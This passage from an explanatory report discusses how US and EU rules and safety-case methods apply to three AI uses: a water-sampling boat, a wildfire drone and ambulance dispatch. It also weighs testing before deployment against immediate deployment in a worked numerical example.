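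Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and provide human oversight and a way to appeal, according to PilieroMazza and the National Law Review. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that some agencies met the deadline, others reclassified their systems and a few appear to have missed it.

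The memorandum exempts pilot programmes of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. People should be able to opt out when possible, but a fire crew under a drone may not have that choice. The exemption makes staged trials easier to start, but the first real missions may then have the least formal protection.

The memorandum covers an agency's own use of AI, not aviation approval of the product. DOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) keeps the two separate by excluding AI that regulated companies develop or use. So a federal fire agency could satisfy the memorandum and still need FAA permission to fly.

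### Evidence for three uses

The table applies these rules, and the findings on earlier systems, to three uses. Entries that begin "EU law" or "US federal rule" are legal requirements, and the US ones apply only if a federal agency runs the system and it counts as high-impact. All other entries are reasoned proposals, none of which comes from a technical standard.

| | Water-sampling boat | Wildfire observation drone | Ambulance dispatch |
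|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outcome | Hits a swimmer, or produces a map that shows clean water where nobody sampled | Hits a crewed aircraft, or reports that a fire has stopped after it has crossed the road | Leaves a life-threatening call waiting while a suitable ambulance is free |
| Shifts to test | Stronger currents, slow or weak motors, fouled sensors, algae in new places | Stronger wind before and during flight, new fuel types, soot on the lens, worn motors | Surges in calls together with blocked roads, hospital closures, new crew habits |
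| Hidden information | Water the boat has not visited, swimmers below its sensors | Fire behind smoke, wind ahead, aircraft that do not broadcast their position | The patient's true condition, the state of the roads, when crews will be free |
| Comparison system | Model predictive control for steering, fixed and random sites for sampling | A human pilot, and a programmed search pattern | Current dispatchers, the nearest-ambulance rule and the best optimisation method |
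| Fallback | A simple controller that returns to shore, or an operator | A simple controller that circles upwind, then a pilot | The nearest free ambulance, with a dispatcher reviewing. EU law: people can override or stop the system |
| Field evidence | Matched trials in simulation and on the water. US federal rule: testing before use | Flights over prescribed burns, then supervised flights at wildfires. US federal rule: testing before use | Silent running through a busy season, then randomised shifts with advice. EU law: testing against thresholds set beforehand |
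| Monitoring after launch | Comparison of the map with readings at random sites. US federal rule: ongoing monitoring | Takeovers, near misses and the share of flights outside tested conditions. US federal rule: ongoing monitoring | Delays and survival by district, and how often staff override. EU law: automatic logs and monitoring in use |

If the boat works slowly in a closed lake, it needs the least evidence about physical danger, but it needs as much evidence as the others about the accuracy of its record. For dispatch, field evidence from major accidents is the hardest requirement to meet. Such accidents are too rare for live trials, so the safety case has to rely on replay, simulation and exercises with real staff.

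### How safe is safe enough?

AMLAS does not set the acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for that level: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting. These sources can conflict. For example, a new dispatch policy might do better than current dispatchers on average but cause a kind of death that the public finds intolerable.

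Some people may hold that certain outcomes should be prohibited whatever the benefits. They can argue that the people who bear a new risk may not be those who gain, as with the valley that lost its ambulance. Software can also repeat one mistake in every control room that uses it, and a service that stops training dispatchers may find it hard to return to the old system. EASA (2026) takes a related position in a conference paper, which says AI "cannot lower safety expectations". This means keeping aviation's present standard, not demanding zero risk.

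Testing cannot show that a system meets a literal zero-failure requirement. Such a requirement is more practical when it applies to the system's actions rather than to outcomes. For example, software can refuse every command to enter closed airspace, but it cannot guarantee that no patient will die waiting for an ambulance, since sometimes every ambulance is busy.

The opposing position is that people also die under present practice, so deployment of a better system should not wait for proof that it is nearly perfect. If a policy would save ten more lives a year, a two-year delay would mean 20 more deaths. The federal memorandum allows for such cases by letting an agency waive a safety requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk.

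Nobody knows in advance whether the system is better. Suppose an ambulance service treats 1,000 cardiac arrests a year and 100 patients survive. Its experts think a new policy has an 80% chance of saving 10 more patients a year and a 20% chance of saving 30 fewer. On average it would save 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 more lives a year, so it seems better than present practice. But if a year of tests could show which case is true, the service could adopt only a good policy and save an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8 more lives in each later year. Compared with adopting the policy immediately, testing first would save 2 fewer lives on average in the first year and 6 more in each later year.

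Starting immediately would be better if the service could recognise a bad policy within weeks and withdraw it. Survival figures are too slow for that, because a loss of 30 lives a year would reduce monthly survivors from about eight to six, a drop that often happens by chance. Response times for cardiac arrests would give an earlier warning, provided the service checked each district separately.

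The alternatives to a learned policy also include conventional rules that improve on present practice. In the benchmark of dispatch rules described earlier, one such rule closed much of the gap between sending the nearest ambulance and dispatching with perfect foresight. If a rule like that is ready to use, delaying the learned policy forgoes only the further improvement it would bring over that rule.

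The threshold can also differ between outcomes in the same system. At night, crewed aircraft often stay on the ground and a fire crew may have no view of the front, so even a drone that sometimes loses the fire could be a large improvement. That improvement does not justify a higher risk of hitting an air tanker the next morning. The service could approve the drone for night flights first and keep it on the ground whenever crewed aircraft are in the area.
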